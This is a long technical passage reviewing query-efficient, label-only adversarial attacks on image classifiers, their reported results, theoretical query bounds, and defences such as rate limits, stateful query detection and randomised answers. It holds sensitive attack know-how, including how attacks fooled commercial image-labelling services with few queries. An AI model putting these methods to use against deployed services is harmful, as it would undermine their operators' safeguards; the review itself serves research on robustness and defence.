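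They also write that on ImageNet, HSJA matches the average distance of Carlini and Wagner's attack, 0.96, after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. That comparison favours HSJA because its runs were untargeted, while Carlini and Wagner's were targeted. On CIFAR-10, where both were targeted, HSJA needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to reach a comparable distance.

### What the convergence proof covers

Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges for an attacker who knows the true gradient. The proof assumes two classes and a smooth margin whose gradient never vanishes on the boundary. Let c_t be the cosine of the angle between the change so far and the gradient at iteration t. If the step length is the current distance times t^(−q), with q between 1/2 and 1, then

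1 − c_t ≤ C·t^(q−1) for some constant C.

A cosine of 1 means that the perturbation points along the normal to the boundary, as it must at the nearest boundary point. The cosine can also be 1 at a point that is only locally nearest, so the attack may stop there and return a larger perturbation than necessary.

Unlike the attack in the proof, the practical attack divides the distance by √t, which corresponds to q = 1/2, just outside the range the proof allows. More importantly, it replaces the true normal with an estimate whose cosine with it is perhaps 0.02.

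### Fewer dimensions, or a head start

The squared cosine is proportional to B/d, so an attacker can raise it by increasing B or by reducing d. QEBA (2020) follows HSJA but draws its probes from a lower-dimensional space, such as that of smooth, low-frequency patterns.

An attacker can draw probes on a coarse 56-by-56 colour grid and enlarge them to fit the photograph. The grid has 9,408 features, a sixteenth of the original. If the whole normal lay in the space of enlarged probes, 100 probes would give a cosine of 0.08 instead of 0.02. If the space held half of the normal's squared length, the cosine would be 0.06. A randomly chosen space of this size would hold only about a sixteenth, so the gain would disappear. QEBA therefore depends on the normals of image classifiers being fairly smooth.

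Xu and colleagues re-ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. After 2,000 queries on the convolutional network Inception-v4, the mean L2 distance was 44.53 for HSJA and 16.54 for QEBA. On a Swin Transformer, the distances were 45.86 and 31.11. QEBA's smaller improvement there suggests that its low-dimensional space captures less of what affects the transformer's output.

A substitute model can also supply a starting direction. If a gradient computed on the substitute has a cosine of 0.2 with the normal to the target's decision boundary, it is equivalent to about 9,500 random probes and requires no queries to the target. Brunner and colleagues used substitute gradients to bias the proposals of the Boundary Attack. Liu and colleagues warn that the benefit drops sharply when the substitute and target have different architectures or when the images come from a different domain.

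### Searching for the direction with the nearest boundary

The OPT attack (2019) turns the problem into a search over directions. For a direction θ from the original image x, it defines

f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ meets the attacker's goal.

If no λ works, f(θ) is infinite. Minimising f over all directions gives the smallest L2 perturbation. Unlike the label, f usually changes gradually, so the attacker can estimate its slope along u as (f(θ + εu) − f(θ))/ε for small ε. But each value of f requires a binary search. A search of 10 queries locates the boundary to within 0.001 on an interval of length 1, so measuring 200 slopes takes about 2,000 queries.

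Sign-OPT (2020) needs only one query per slope. It tests the new direction θ + εu at the old distance f(θ). If the image there is adversarial, the boundary in the new direction is no further away, so the slope is negative or zero. Otherwise, Sign-OPT records a positive slope, which can be wrong if the new ray enters the adversarial region and leaves it again before reaching the old distance. The attack adds up the directions, each multiplied by the sign of its slope, and moves θ in the opposite direction to the sum. According to Liu and colleagues, it typically uses 200 directions per step.

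Discarding the steepness of each slope reduces accuracy somewhat. With B perpendicular directions, exact slopes would give an average squared cosine of B/d, while the signs alone give about 0.64·B/d using a tenth of the queries.

Sign-OPT resembles HSJA despite its different formulation. Both add up random directions, each weighted by a sign, but Sign-OPT's probes all lie at the same distance from the original image, whereas HSJA's probes surround the boundary point.

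### RayS and ADBA

RayS (2020) searches only directions in which every feature moves by the same amount, up or down. This suits the L-infinity distance, because the smallest change to an input that flips a linear classifier's label has that form. A direction is then a list of d signs, and g(direction) is the L-infinity distance at which the label changes.

RayS starts with all signs positive. It flips the signs of whole blocks, keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary, and then divides the image into smaller blocks. In the two-pixel example, the direction (+1, +1) never reaches label B. Flipping the first sign gives a distance of 0.68, and flipping the second as well gives 0.34. Large blocks work at first because neighbouring pixels tend to affect the classifier in the same way.

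RayS uses one query to check whether the image at the current best distance along a flipped direction is adversarial. If it isn't, the direction can't be an improvement, so RayS runs a full binary search only for directions that pass this check.

*ADBA* (2024) also avoids most of those binary searches. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both new directions at the same distance. If only one is adversarial, its boundary is nearer, and the attacker learns this without finding either boundary's exact distance.

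Suppose the current best distance is 0.40 and the two new directions have boundaries at 0.35 and 0.22. Both are adversarial at 0.40, so ADBA tries 0.20, where neither is. At 0.30, only the second is adversarial, so ADBA keeps it and records a best distance of 0.30. This takes six queries. Measuring both distances to within 0.001 would take about 18. (After both directions succeed at 0.40, the printed pseudocode lowers the top of the search interval to the untested 0.20 instead of leaving it at 0.40, so it would never try 0.30. The accompanying text describes the correct procedure.)

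A variant, ADBA-md, sets the trial distance at the median of the typical distribution of boundary distances instead of halving the interval. The boundary distances of two independent directions fall on opposite sides of the median half the time, so the attacker needs two trial distances on average. Each takes two queries, which agrees with the reported average of four queries per comparison.

ADBA does not compare the winner with the previous best direction. The boundary along that previous direction may be nearer than the recorded distance, so ADBA can replace a good direction with a worse one. The ADBA paper argues that checking for this would double the number of queries and hardly improve the result.

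### ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT

Xu and colleagues add momentum to the direction search. Their attack, ARS-OPT, from December 2025, keeps the current direction θ and a second direction m that accumulates earlier steps. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Form a look-ahead direction (1 − α)θ + αm, where α is between 0 and 1.
2. At the look-ahead direction, use one-query sign tests to find an estimated uphill direction v.
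3. Measure the slope of f along v with binary searches.
4. Step from the look-ahead direction against v to get the new θ, and update m with a rescaled version of the same estimate.

The rescaling corrects a bias in the estimate, which is too short on average because the measured slope along v captures only the part of the gradient in that direction. With 100 probes on the photograph, the correction multiplies the estimate by about 2,350. The attack uses this larger estimate only for m, with a small step size.

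PARS-OPT adds gradients from substitute models. A substitute's boundary distance comes from a binary search, which the attacker can't differentiate directly, so PARS-OPT holds that distance fixed and differentiates the gap between the substitute's logits at the boundary. The result points in the same direction as the distance's gradient or in the opposite direction. PARS-OPT then measures the slope of the target's boundary distance along each substitute gradient separately. If a substitute's gradient is unhelpful, the slope is near zero, so the gradient has little influence and wastes only the queries used to measure it.

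Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the algorithm, the expected gap between the distance found and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that f is smooth and convex, but f can't be convex unless it is constant. If f is 0.4 in one direction and 0.6 in another, adding ever larger multiples of the second direction to the first must move f from 0.4 towards 0.6, where it levels off, because f depends only on direction. A convex function can't level off once it has begun to rise, so the theorem gives a reason to try momentum but doesn't guarantee faster convergence on a neural network.

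Momentum helped in most of the settings tested. On the Swin Transformer, the mean L2 distance after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks was 7.21 for ARS-OPT and 9.90 for Sign-OPT. For targeted attacks after 20,000 queries, the distances were 6.96 and 19.95. But in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, plain ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT at every query budget from 4,000 upwards.

Using fewer dimensions helped more than momentum on Inception-v4. A version of ARS-OPT that draws its probes from the 56-by-56 colour grid reached 3.92 after 10,000 untargeted queries, against 9.30 for the ordinary version. QEBA did slightly better, at 3.66. The low-dimensional ARS-OPT had the best targeted results on both networks after 20,000 queries, with 7.38 on Inception-v4 and 3.79 on the transformer.

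Substitute models helped most when queries were scarce. With 2,000 queries in untargeted attacks on the transformer, ARS-OPT reached 41.91, while PARS-OPT reached 29.26 with a convolutional substitute and 12.73 with a transformer-based one added. The improvement from adding the transformer-based substitute fits the warning about mismatched architectures. Against CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the success rate after 10,000 queries was 19.4% for Sign-OPT, 30.7% for ARS-OPT and 78.8% for PARS-OPT with two substitutes. An attack counted as successful if the typical change was below about eight of the 255 steps per colour value.

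### A better starting direction

Liu and colleagues concentrate on the first few dozen queries. RayS and ADBA start with all signs positive, whatever the image looks like. DPAttack, the low-cost attack that Liu and colleagues describe in their January 2026 paper, derives its starting signs from the image without sending a query:

1. Separate the picture into brightness and colour channels and divide it into small square blocks.
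2. Rewrite each block as a sum of patterns that range from smooth to finely striped, using the discrete cosine transform.
3. Measure how much the strength of each pattern varies across the blocks.
4. Draw random noise with the same variation, turn it back into pixels and keep only the signs.

The reasoning is that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary pictures. On ResNet-50, the median L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.069 along these directions, compared with 0.339 along ADBA's starting direction and 0.533 along RayS's. The tests used a limit of 0.05, so the attack was close to success on many images before the search began.

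DPAttack then flips signs in pairs of blocks, as ADBA does, but its blocks follow the starting pattern. It treats each run of equal signs as one unit, which leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units instead of 150,528 features. When only one direction in a pair succeeds, DPAttack also stores that direction and compares it with later candidates.

In an ablation test against a vision transformer, the new start and the new search raised the success rate only when used together. With up to 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images from either the all-positive start or the new one. The new search also succeeded on 75.5% from the all-positive start, but on 85.5% from the new start.

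In theory, structured probes can estimate the gradient's direction with far fewer samples than random guessing. For a CIFAR-10 picture, Liu and colleagues' bound gives about 1.5 × 10¹³ random sign vectors for an even chance that one has a cosine of at least 0.1 with the gradient. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives about 47 million. Xu and colleagues' formula implies that averaging the labels of 48 perpendicular probes would give the same cosine. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, block flipping comes to approximate the gradient's signs, the direction that FGSM uses.

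The case for the new search is less well supported. The proofs assume that the gradient's signs come in coherent blocks. They compare the roughly log₂(d/|block|) steps per block that ordinary halving takes with the number of runs that overlap the block. But the paper's measurements show that in convolutional networks, the most important gradient signs change at almost every pixel. A one-pixel block always overlaps exactly one run, so the favourable count of about one doesn't show that the search can correct a wrong sign in the middle of a longer run.

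DPAttack's advantage over ADBA was largest at small query budgets. With up to 50 queries on ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% of 200 images and ADBA on 22.5%. Both reached 100% with up to 5,000 queries, where the median successful attack took 39 queries for DPAttack and 102 for ADBA. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses its block size during the attack, which takes about 15 queries. Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services at the same limit of 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with an average of about 20 queries, compared with 33% to 83% for ADBA.

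On an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples, the lead was much smaller. With 1,000 queries, the success rates were 44.5% for RayS, 45.0% for ADBA and 48.5% for DPAttack.

### GuidedRay and targeted attacks

RayS works badly with a chosen target class because few sign directions lead to it. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that RayS failed to find a direction that reached the target class for every ImageNet image they tested, even with 10,000 queries per image.

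GuidedRay, from September 2026, uses a reference picture of the target class to choose a direction. At each pixel, it takes only the sign of the difference between the reference and the original. Because this discards the sizes of the differences, the direction may miss the target class, even though the reference belongs to it. An attack such as HSJA avoids this problem because it can start at the reference itself.

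GuidedRay therefore tries many variations of the reference, adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and computes the signs again for each. It tests each resulting direction with one query, at the same L2 distance from the original as the altered reference. If the model returns the target class, GuidedRay measures the distance to the boundary and continues with RayS's block flipping. If not, it discards the direction, even though that direction might have worked at another distance.

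A varied set of directions is more likely to include at least one that reaches the target class. On CIFAR-10, sets of 200 varied directions did so in 98% of trials, compared with 73% for sets of 200 similar directions.

Some of the rates Yuan and colleagues report are hard to reconcile. When they tested 200 distances along each direction, 10.1% of the directions from ImageNet references reached the target class. Their one-query test checks only one distance, yet it accepted 47.2% of such directions. Part of the difference may arise because the longer scan clips pixels to their valid range and the formula for the one-query test doesn't.

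With one reference and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity limit of 0.03, compared with 69.5% for Bounce, the best rival. On ImageNet, at a limit of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% and HSJA on 35.5%. A limit of 0.2 allows each pixel value to change by up to 51 out of 255, which people can easily see. Even with 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a starting direction for only 42.0% of the ImageNet images, so finding one appears to be the main obstacle. With 30 references instead of one, its success rate rose to 77.4%.

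The advantage almost disappears when any wrong label counts as success. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, GuidedRay and RayS both succeeded on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries.

### Comparing the reported results

Each row of the table gives results from one test, for untargeted attacks unless stated otherwise. Success rates are for the stated limit.

| Tested by | ImageNet model | Norm and goal | Queries | Result |
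|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | L2 | 5,000 | Median distance: Boundary Attack 31.95, OPT 13.91, HSJA 2.30 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 5,000 | Median distance: OPT 0.271, Boundary Attack 0.234, HSJA 0.017 |
| Xu and colleagues | Inception-v4 | L2 | 10,000 | Mean distance: HSJA 11.65, ARS-OPT 9.30, Sign-OPT 8.79, QEBA 3.66, PARS-OPT with two substitutes 3.05 |
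| Xu and colleagues | Swin Transformer | L2 | 10,000 | Mean distance: HSJA 10.64, Sign-OPT 9.90, ARS-OPT 7.21, QEBA 7.02, PARS-OPT with two substitutes 3.23 |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 100 | Success: HSJA 15.0%, RayS 25.0%, ADBA 49.5%, DPAttack 66.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 1,000 | Success: HSJA 20.5%, RayS 89.5%, ADBA 93.5%, DPAttack 97.5% |
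| Yuan and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | L-infinity ≤ 0.03 | 5,000 | Success: Sign-OPT 7.8%, HSJA 19.2%, RayS 93.4%, GuidedRay 93.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | L-infinity ≤ 0.2, targeted | 5,000 | Success: RayS 0%, Sign-OPT 6.1%, HSJA 35.5%, GuidedRay 40.2% |

Only results in the same row are directly comparable. A mean is usually higher than a median when a few images are very hard to attack, and L2 distances tend to grow with image size. Inception-v4 takes 299-by-299 images, which are larger than those the other networks take. Even within a row, PARS-OPT has an advantage because it uses substitute models and the other attacks do not. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) compiled published results for 20 black-box attacks and found that new papers often leave out comparisons with other leading attacks. They argue that success rates are comparable only if the attackers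 work under the same conditions.

Published results for HSJA differ widely. Chen and colleagues report a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, so at least half of their images would meet a limit of 0.05. Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 21.0% with that limit and the same number of queries and type of network. Yuan and colleagues report 19.2%, which is also far lower than the original results suggest, though they used a different network. Running HSJA's L2 version in an L-infinity test could produce such a gap, as could differences in code or settings.

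RayS probably beats HSJA under L-infinity, but by less than the newer tests show. Even in Chen and colleagues' own measurements, HSJA's median distance after 1,000 queries was 0.057, so fewer than half of their images would have met a limit of 0.05. Liu and colleagues report that 89.5% did for RayS.

Tests by researchers who did not design the attacks support several other gains. Xu and colleagues confirmed that QEBA improves on HSJA under L2, and that Sign-OPT overtakes HSJA by the 4,000th query in untargeted attacks on both networks. Liu and colleagues confirmed ADBA's advantage over RayS at small query budgets on an ordinary network, but found almost no advantage on networks trained on adversarial examples. Both groups were presenting rival attacks, so they had little reason to tune the older ones carefully.

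The figures for ARS-OPT, PARS-OPT, DPAttack and GuidedRay all come from the teams that designed them. Xu and colleagues compared PARS-OPT with Prior-OPT, an earlier attack that also uses substitute models, but the two teams overlap, so this isn't an independent check on either attack. With two substitutes on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT reached a much smaller distance than Prior-OPT after 2,000 queries (9.91 compared with 13.42), but after 10,000 the distances were nearly equal, at 3.05 and 3.12.

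## Is there a minimum number of queries, and can a defender raise it?

Theory gives useful minimum query counts for a few simple kinds of classifier, but guarantees very little for a trained deep network. Defenders can still make queries slower, more expensive or less informative, and these measures hinder some attacks much more than others.

### Linear classifiers and convex classes

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier from its answers to evade it, and tested their methods on spam filters. The attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through. A family of classifiers counts as easy to evade if some method can always find a change within a chosen factor of the smallest one that works, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features, d.

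Linear classifiers are easy in this sense under a weighted L1 distance, which multiplies the size of each feature's change by that feature's coefficient and adds the results. The evasion with the smallest distance changes only the feature whose classifier weight is largest relative to its coefficient. To find that feature, the attacker locates the decision boundary between the two starting messages, then runs one binary search per feature to estimate the weights. If each search takes L queries, the total for d features is about L·d.

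Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give a formula for L. If the attacker knows two values that bracket the smallest distance, with ratio G, and wants to get within a factor of 1 + ε, then

L = log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up.

For G = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, L is 10, so the attack would take about 1.5 million queries for a 224-by-224 colour photograph.

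Nelson and colleagues also extend the result to any classifier for which one of the two classes forms a convex set. If the original input belongs to the convex class, the attacker picks a distance C and tests the 2d inputs that differ from the original by C in a single feature, up or down. If all of them keep the original label, so does every input within L1 distance C, because the class is convex and those inputs lie between the tested points. If one of them changes the label, it evades the classifier at distance C. A binary search on C then approximates the smallest distance at which evasion is possible.

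The curved two-pixel classifier from earlier sections fits this case because its class A is convex within the valid range. The original image is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the attacker knows that the smallest L1 distance is between 0.1 and 0.77. The first test uses the geometric mean, 0.28, and all four points have label A. The second uses 0.46, and (0.8, 0.14) has label B, so the smallest distance is between 0.28 and 0.46. Its true value is 0.45, reached by changing only the second pixel.

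This method takes up to 2d·L queries. A refined version searches one direction for several steps before checking the others, so the number of queries grows as about √L·d instead of L·d. The saving is modest at ordinary accuracy. For a linear classifier with L = 10, the proven upper limit drops from about 10d queries to about 9d.

No method can do much better in the worst case. Nelson and colleagues prove that every attack needs at least d queries for some classifier whose original class is convex, whatever convex distance the attacker uses.

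Minimising the L2 distance takes far more queries. When the original class is convex, the minimum is α^((d−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1). To guarantee a distance within a factor of two of the smallest on a 784-pixel digit, α is 4/3 and the minimum is about 7 × 10⁴⁸. The attacker needs so many queries to rule out a closer evasion, because points with the original label rule out only the region between them, and surrounding a ball closely takes exponentially many points. The 2d points along the axes guarantee an L2 distance only to within a factor of √d, or 28 for the digit. With a linear classifier, the attacker can avoid this problem by estimating the weights and calculating the nearest point.

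If the other class is the convex one, a method based on random sampling handles L2 as well. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of d⁵ queries, which is polynomial but comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ for a digit image.

All these results assume a fixed classifier with no randomness and an attacker who can submit any list of feature values. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real spammer has to submit actual emails and may not know all the features.

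### A bound from what the attacker doesn't know

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, start from the share of inputs on which a white-box attacker can fool the classifier within an L2 limit. They define query complexity as the fewest queries with which some attacker can reach half that share, with at least 99% probability over the random choice of training data.

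This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training algorithm. Only the training examples and any random choices made during training are secret. The attacker must finish all its queries before committing to a perturbation for every possible input, much as in a transfer attack. The query count is therefore per classifier, whereas the Boundary Attack needs new queries for each image.

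The lower bound comes from a counting argument. After q yes-or-no answers, a fixed strategy can end in at most 2^q different plans. Suppose that no single plan works on more than a fraction p of the classifiers that training could produce. All the plans together then work on at most 2^q·p of them, so succeeding 99% of the time requires

q ≥ log₂(0.99/p).

If the best plan works on one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this bound in terms of entropy, because the fraction of classifiers on which the best plan works is small when the decision boundary varies unpredictably from one training run to the next.

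Their main example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The data lie on two parallel line segments of length m, one for each class, and the classifier has 2m training examples. Where the examples are sparse, the decision boundary can come close to a segment or cross it, and an attacker can exploit these places. Finding one reveals almost nothing about distant parts of the segments, so the number of queries the attacker needs grows at least in proportion to m. Unlike the general definition, the proof requires the attacker to reach a fraction 1 − λ of the white-box success rate, where λ depends on the gap between the segments.

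A linear classifier trained on the same data has a straight boundary. Two binary searches find two points on it, which determine the line, so the number of queries doesn't grow with m. The number of queries an attack needs can therefore depend as much on the learning algorithm as on the task.

Głuch and Urbanke also examine a small quadratic network that separates two concentric spheres. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid with about d² parameters, so they expect that an attack could work with about d² queries. For a simplified model of the network's errors, they prove a minimum number of queries proportional to d.

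### Easy attacks make robust learning easy

In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) relate the number of queries to the amount of data needed to train a robust classifier. They consider an attacker that finds an adversarial example for every input that has one, queries only points within the permitted perturbations, and makes a total number of queries that grows linearly with the number of inputs.

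Linear classifiers in two dimensions show that the number of queries needed depends on how distance is measured. Under an L1 limit, checking the four corners of the permitted region is enough to find an adversarial example if one exists. Under an L2 limit the region is a disc, and no fixed number of queries is enough for every case, because the decision boundary may cut off a sliver between the tested points. A finite number is enough if the tester may ignore perturbations that only just fit within a slightly larger disc.

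If an attacker with all three properties exists for a family of classifiers, a learner can add every point the attacker would query to its training data, which makes the dataset only a constant factor larger. A classifier that labels this larger set correctly is robust on the original training inputs. The number of examples needed is then on the order of t·log² t, where t is the family's VC dimension (the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way) divided by the square of the permitted error.

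The theorem also requires that some classifier in the family labels all the permitted variations correctly, and that a small part of the training data is enough to reconstruct a suitable classifier from the family. Ashtiani and colleagues say that many natural families meet the second condition, but it is still an open question whether all families with a finite VC dimension do.

The theorem also implies that if robust learning needs far more data, no such attacker exists. Ashtiani and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples would then be hard to find, but this goes further than the theorem, which still allows an attacker that fails on a few inputs or queries points outside the limit. The Boundary Attack starts well outside the limit and has no guarantee of success, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

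### What the theorems leave open for deep networks

The classes of a deep network need not be convex, so the efficient methods of Nelson and colleagues aren't guaranteed to work on one. Their lower bounds apply to the hardest classifiers in a family, and a trained network may be much easier to attack. On ResNet-50, the median successful attack by Liu and colleagues took 39 queries, although each image has 150,528 features. This doesn't contradict the minimum of d queries, because the attack accepts any perturbation within a fixed limit, even if it is far from the smallest, and exploits regularities in natural images.

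The entropy bound is valid for deep networks, but nobody can easily calculate p for one. Głuch and Urbanke offer a simpler bound based on accuracy:

q ≥ log₂(η/(3Cδ)).

Here δ is the error rate, η is the white-box attacker's success rate, and Cδ is an upper bound on the probability that training produces a classifier that misclassifies any given input near the data. With an error rate of 1%, a white-box success rate of 100% and C = 1, the guaranteed minimum is six queries. An error rate of 10⁻²⁰ would raise it only to 65. Attacking a real network may take far more queries, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

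### Rate limits, prices and flagged queries

The simplest defence is to limit the number of queries per account or charge for each one. If a service charged one dollar per thousand queries and allowed each account 1,000 a day, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries for one photograph would cost $1,200 and take a single account more than three years. Its 4,555 queries for a looser distance limit would cost less than $5 and take five days. In 2026, Liu and colleagues fooled commercial services with an average of about 20 queries per successful image, which would cost two cents at the same rate. These measures therefore do little against an attacker who needs one picture that passes, although they hinder someone who wants to measure the decision boundary precisely. Attackers can also spread queries over several accounts, and the limit restricts honest customers with large workloads.

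If flagged queries are worse for an attacker than others, as Debenedetti and colleagues argue for filters of harmful content, the ranking of attacks can reverse. The Boundary Attack triggers 3,843 flags in 4,555 queries. Suppose a hypothetical attack needs 10,000 queries but triggers only 1,000 flags. If flags carry no extra penalty, the Boundary Attack is better because it needs less than half as many queries. If each flag is as bad for the attacker as more than about 1.9 extra queries, the slower attack is better. If the service closes an account after ten flags, the Boundary Attack uses up 385 accounts and the slower one 100. HopSkipJumpAttack also does badly under this rule, because its probes surround a point on the boundary and up to about half of them land on the flagged side.

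The argument applies only if one class is suspicious. A service that names objects in photographs has no reason to penalise a customer for submitting pictures of cats.

### Looking for similar queries

A label-only attack sends many slight variations of one image, whereas most customers send unrelated images. Stateful detection exploits this difference by storing each account's recent queries, measuring how close each new query is to them, and raising an alarm when too many are nearly the same. HopSkipJumpAttack is easy to detect this way because its probes can differ by much less than one step in an ordinary pixel's value.

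Comparing every new image with every stored one would take a lot of computation. Blacklight, a detector of this type, instead stores a compact fingerprint of each query. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes short codes called hashes from many overlapping pieces of the image, and keeps some of the hashes as the fingerprint. Nearly identical images share many hashes, so the service can find matches with a fast lookup. The service can also pool fingerprints from all its accounts, so an attacker gains less by opening new accounts.

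The alarm threshold determines how many similar queries an attacker can make before being detected. A threshold of 50 would interrupt the Boundary Attack almost at once, but an attack that needs only 20 queries would succeed before triggering the alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks, but it also flags more customers who upload successive video frames or several crops of one photograph. Because attacks in 2026 need few queries, the threshold is harder to choose.

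Adaptive attackers, who take the detector into account, have weakened defences of this kind. A detector's success against attacks that ignore it is therefore weak evidence of security. A better test is how many queries and accounts an attacker who knows how the detector works needs to succeed.

### Random answers

A defender can also return a wrong label now and then. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, tested this on 500 MNIST images by replacing a share of the returned labels with a different digit chosen at random. The table gives the median distance to the decision boundary in the direction each attack found, with the median number of queries in brackets. The distances use the paper's own scale, so they can be compared only with each other.

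| Random labels | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJumpAttack | HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of three answers | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 (14,270) | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) | 0.46 (27,560) |
| 5% | 0.63 (17,856) | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) | 15.58 (27,561) |
| 10% | 0.65 (17,931) | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) | 15.84 (27,551) |

When 5% of labels are random, HopSkipJumpAttack's distance is 3.5 times as large as without noise, and the Boundary Attack's is 34 times as large. One wrong answer during a binary search can leave HopSkipJumpAttack far from the boundary. The Boundary Attack probably fails because it accepts a point on the wrong side whenever a random label makes it look adversarial. Sending each query three times and taking the majority label reduces the chance of such an error from 5% to about 0.7%, but it triples the number of queries and still gives worse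 results than PopSkipJump.

PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJumpAttack for noisy answers. To find the boundary, it models the probability of the original label as an S-shaped curve along the line to the original image. The attack starts with a range of possible positions, slopes and noise levels for this curve, picks the query expected to give the most information about them, and updates the range after each answer.

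PopSkipJump also calculates how many probes it needs to estimate the boundary's normal as accurately as it could without noise. If a fraction ν of the answers flips at random, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2ν, so the number of probes must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ν)². That means 23% more probes at 5% noise and 56% more at 10%. The measured totals grew by 25% and 26%. The formula may overstate the increase at 10% noise because it assumes that every random label misleads the attacker. If an image is already adversarial, a random other digit is usually still a wrong label.

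Random labels are therefore a poor trade-off for the defender. Giving a wrong answer to one honest query in ten increases the number of queries this attack needs by only about a quarter.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested defences that randomise the model or its input, by switching off random parts of the network, adding noise to the image, or cropping and resizing it at random. Against these defences, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as those HopSkipJumpAttack finds on the undefended network. The researchers conclude that the defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to label-only attacks. That is true of perturbation size, but the number of queries can rise by orders of magnitude, and at high noise levels an attack may need a million. This is because the randomness makes the label almost random near the boundary, so each query reveals little. A service that also limits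 queries could gain some protection from these defences, if its customers can tolerate less reliable answers.

An attacker can average out fresh noise with enough queries, but not a secret random choice that stays fixed. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that adds such a choice to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its error rate. The minimum number of queries it guarantees is proportional to s/(ε√d), where s is the distance between the classes, ε is the attacker's L2 limit and d is the number of input dimensions. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a guarantee of 1,000 queries on a 784-pixel digit covers only perturbations shorter than s/28,000.

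## How can one tell that an attack has found the smallest perturbation?

An attack can't show by itself that it has found the smallest perturbation. If it changes a digit's label with an L-infinity perturbation of 0.08, one forward pass confirms the result and proves that the smallest perturbation is no larger than 0.08, but a smaller one may still exist. A failed attack proves nothing, because the search may have stalled. A successful attack thus gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with a proof, which gives a lower bound by showing that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. The gap between the two bounds limits how much larger the attack's perturbation can be than the smallest one.

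### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

Most of the networks in these tests use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each ReLU is either off (output 0) or on (output z). For a fixed combination of on and off ReLUs, the network is linear, and finding the nearest adversarial point is easy. But a network with 72 ReLUs has up to 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations.

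*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, describes a solver that avoids trying most combinations of on and off ReLUs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver corrects these violations as it runs and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when it has to. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Carlini, Katz and colleagues, cites the proof by Katz's team that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on some networks.

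Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that it is hard even to guarantee an answer within a certain factor of the smallest L1 distance. Good lower bounds are as hard to find as good upper bounds, because each can be turned into the other. For example, doubling a lower bound that is at least half the true minimum gives an upper bound that is at most twice the minimum.

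### Bracketing the true distance

Weng and colleagues compute lower bounds on the smallest perturbation quickly by bounding each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines. If the input z lies between −1 and 1, for example, the output lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. Doing this throughout the network bounds each of its outputs between two linear functions, and the dual-norm formula gives their worst values over perturbations of size at most ε. A binary search then finds the largest ε at which the correct class is still guaranteed to score higher than the target class. The resulting bound is valid but tends to be too low, because the lines allow outputs that no real ReLU can produce, and this error builds up from layer to layer.

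The table gives average L-infinity distances over 100 images with random target classes. The lower bound is the best one computed, and the upper bound comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Network | Lower bound | Exact minimum | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.024 | infeasible | 0.148 |
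| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 units | 0.0009 | infeasible | 0.019 |

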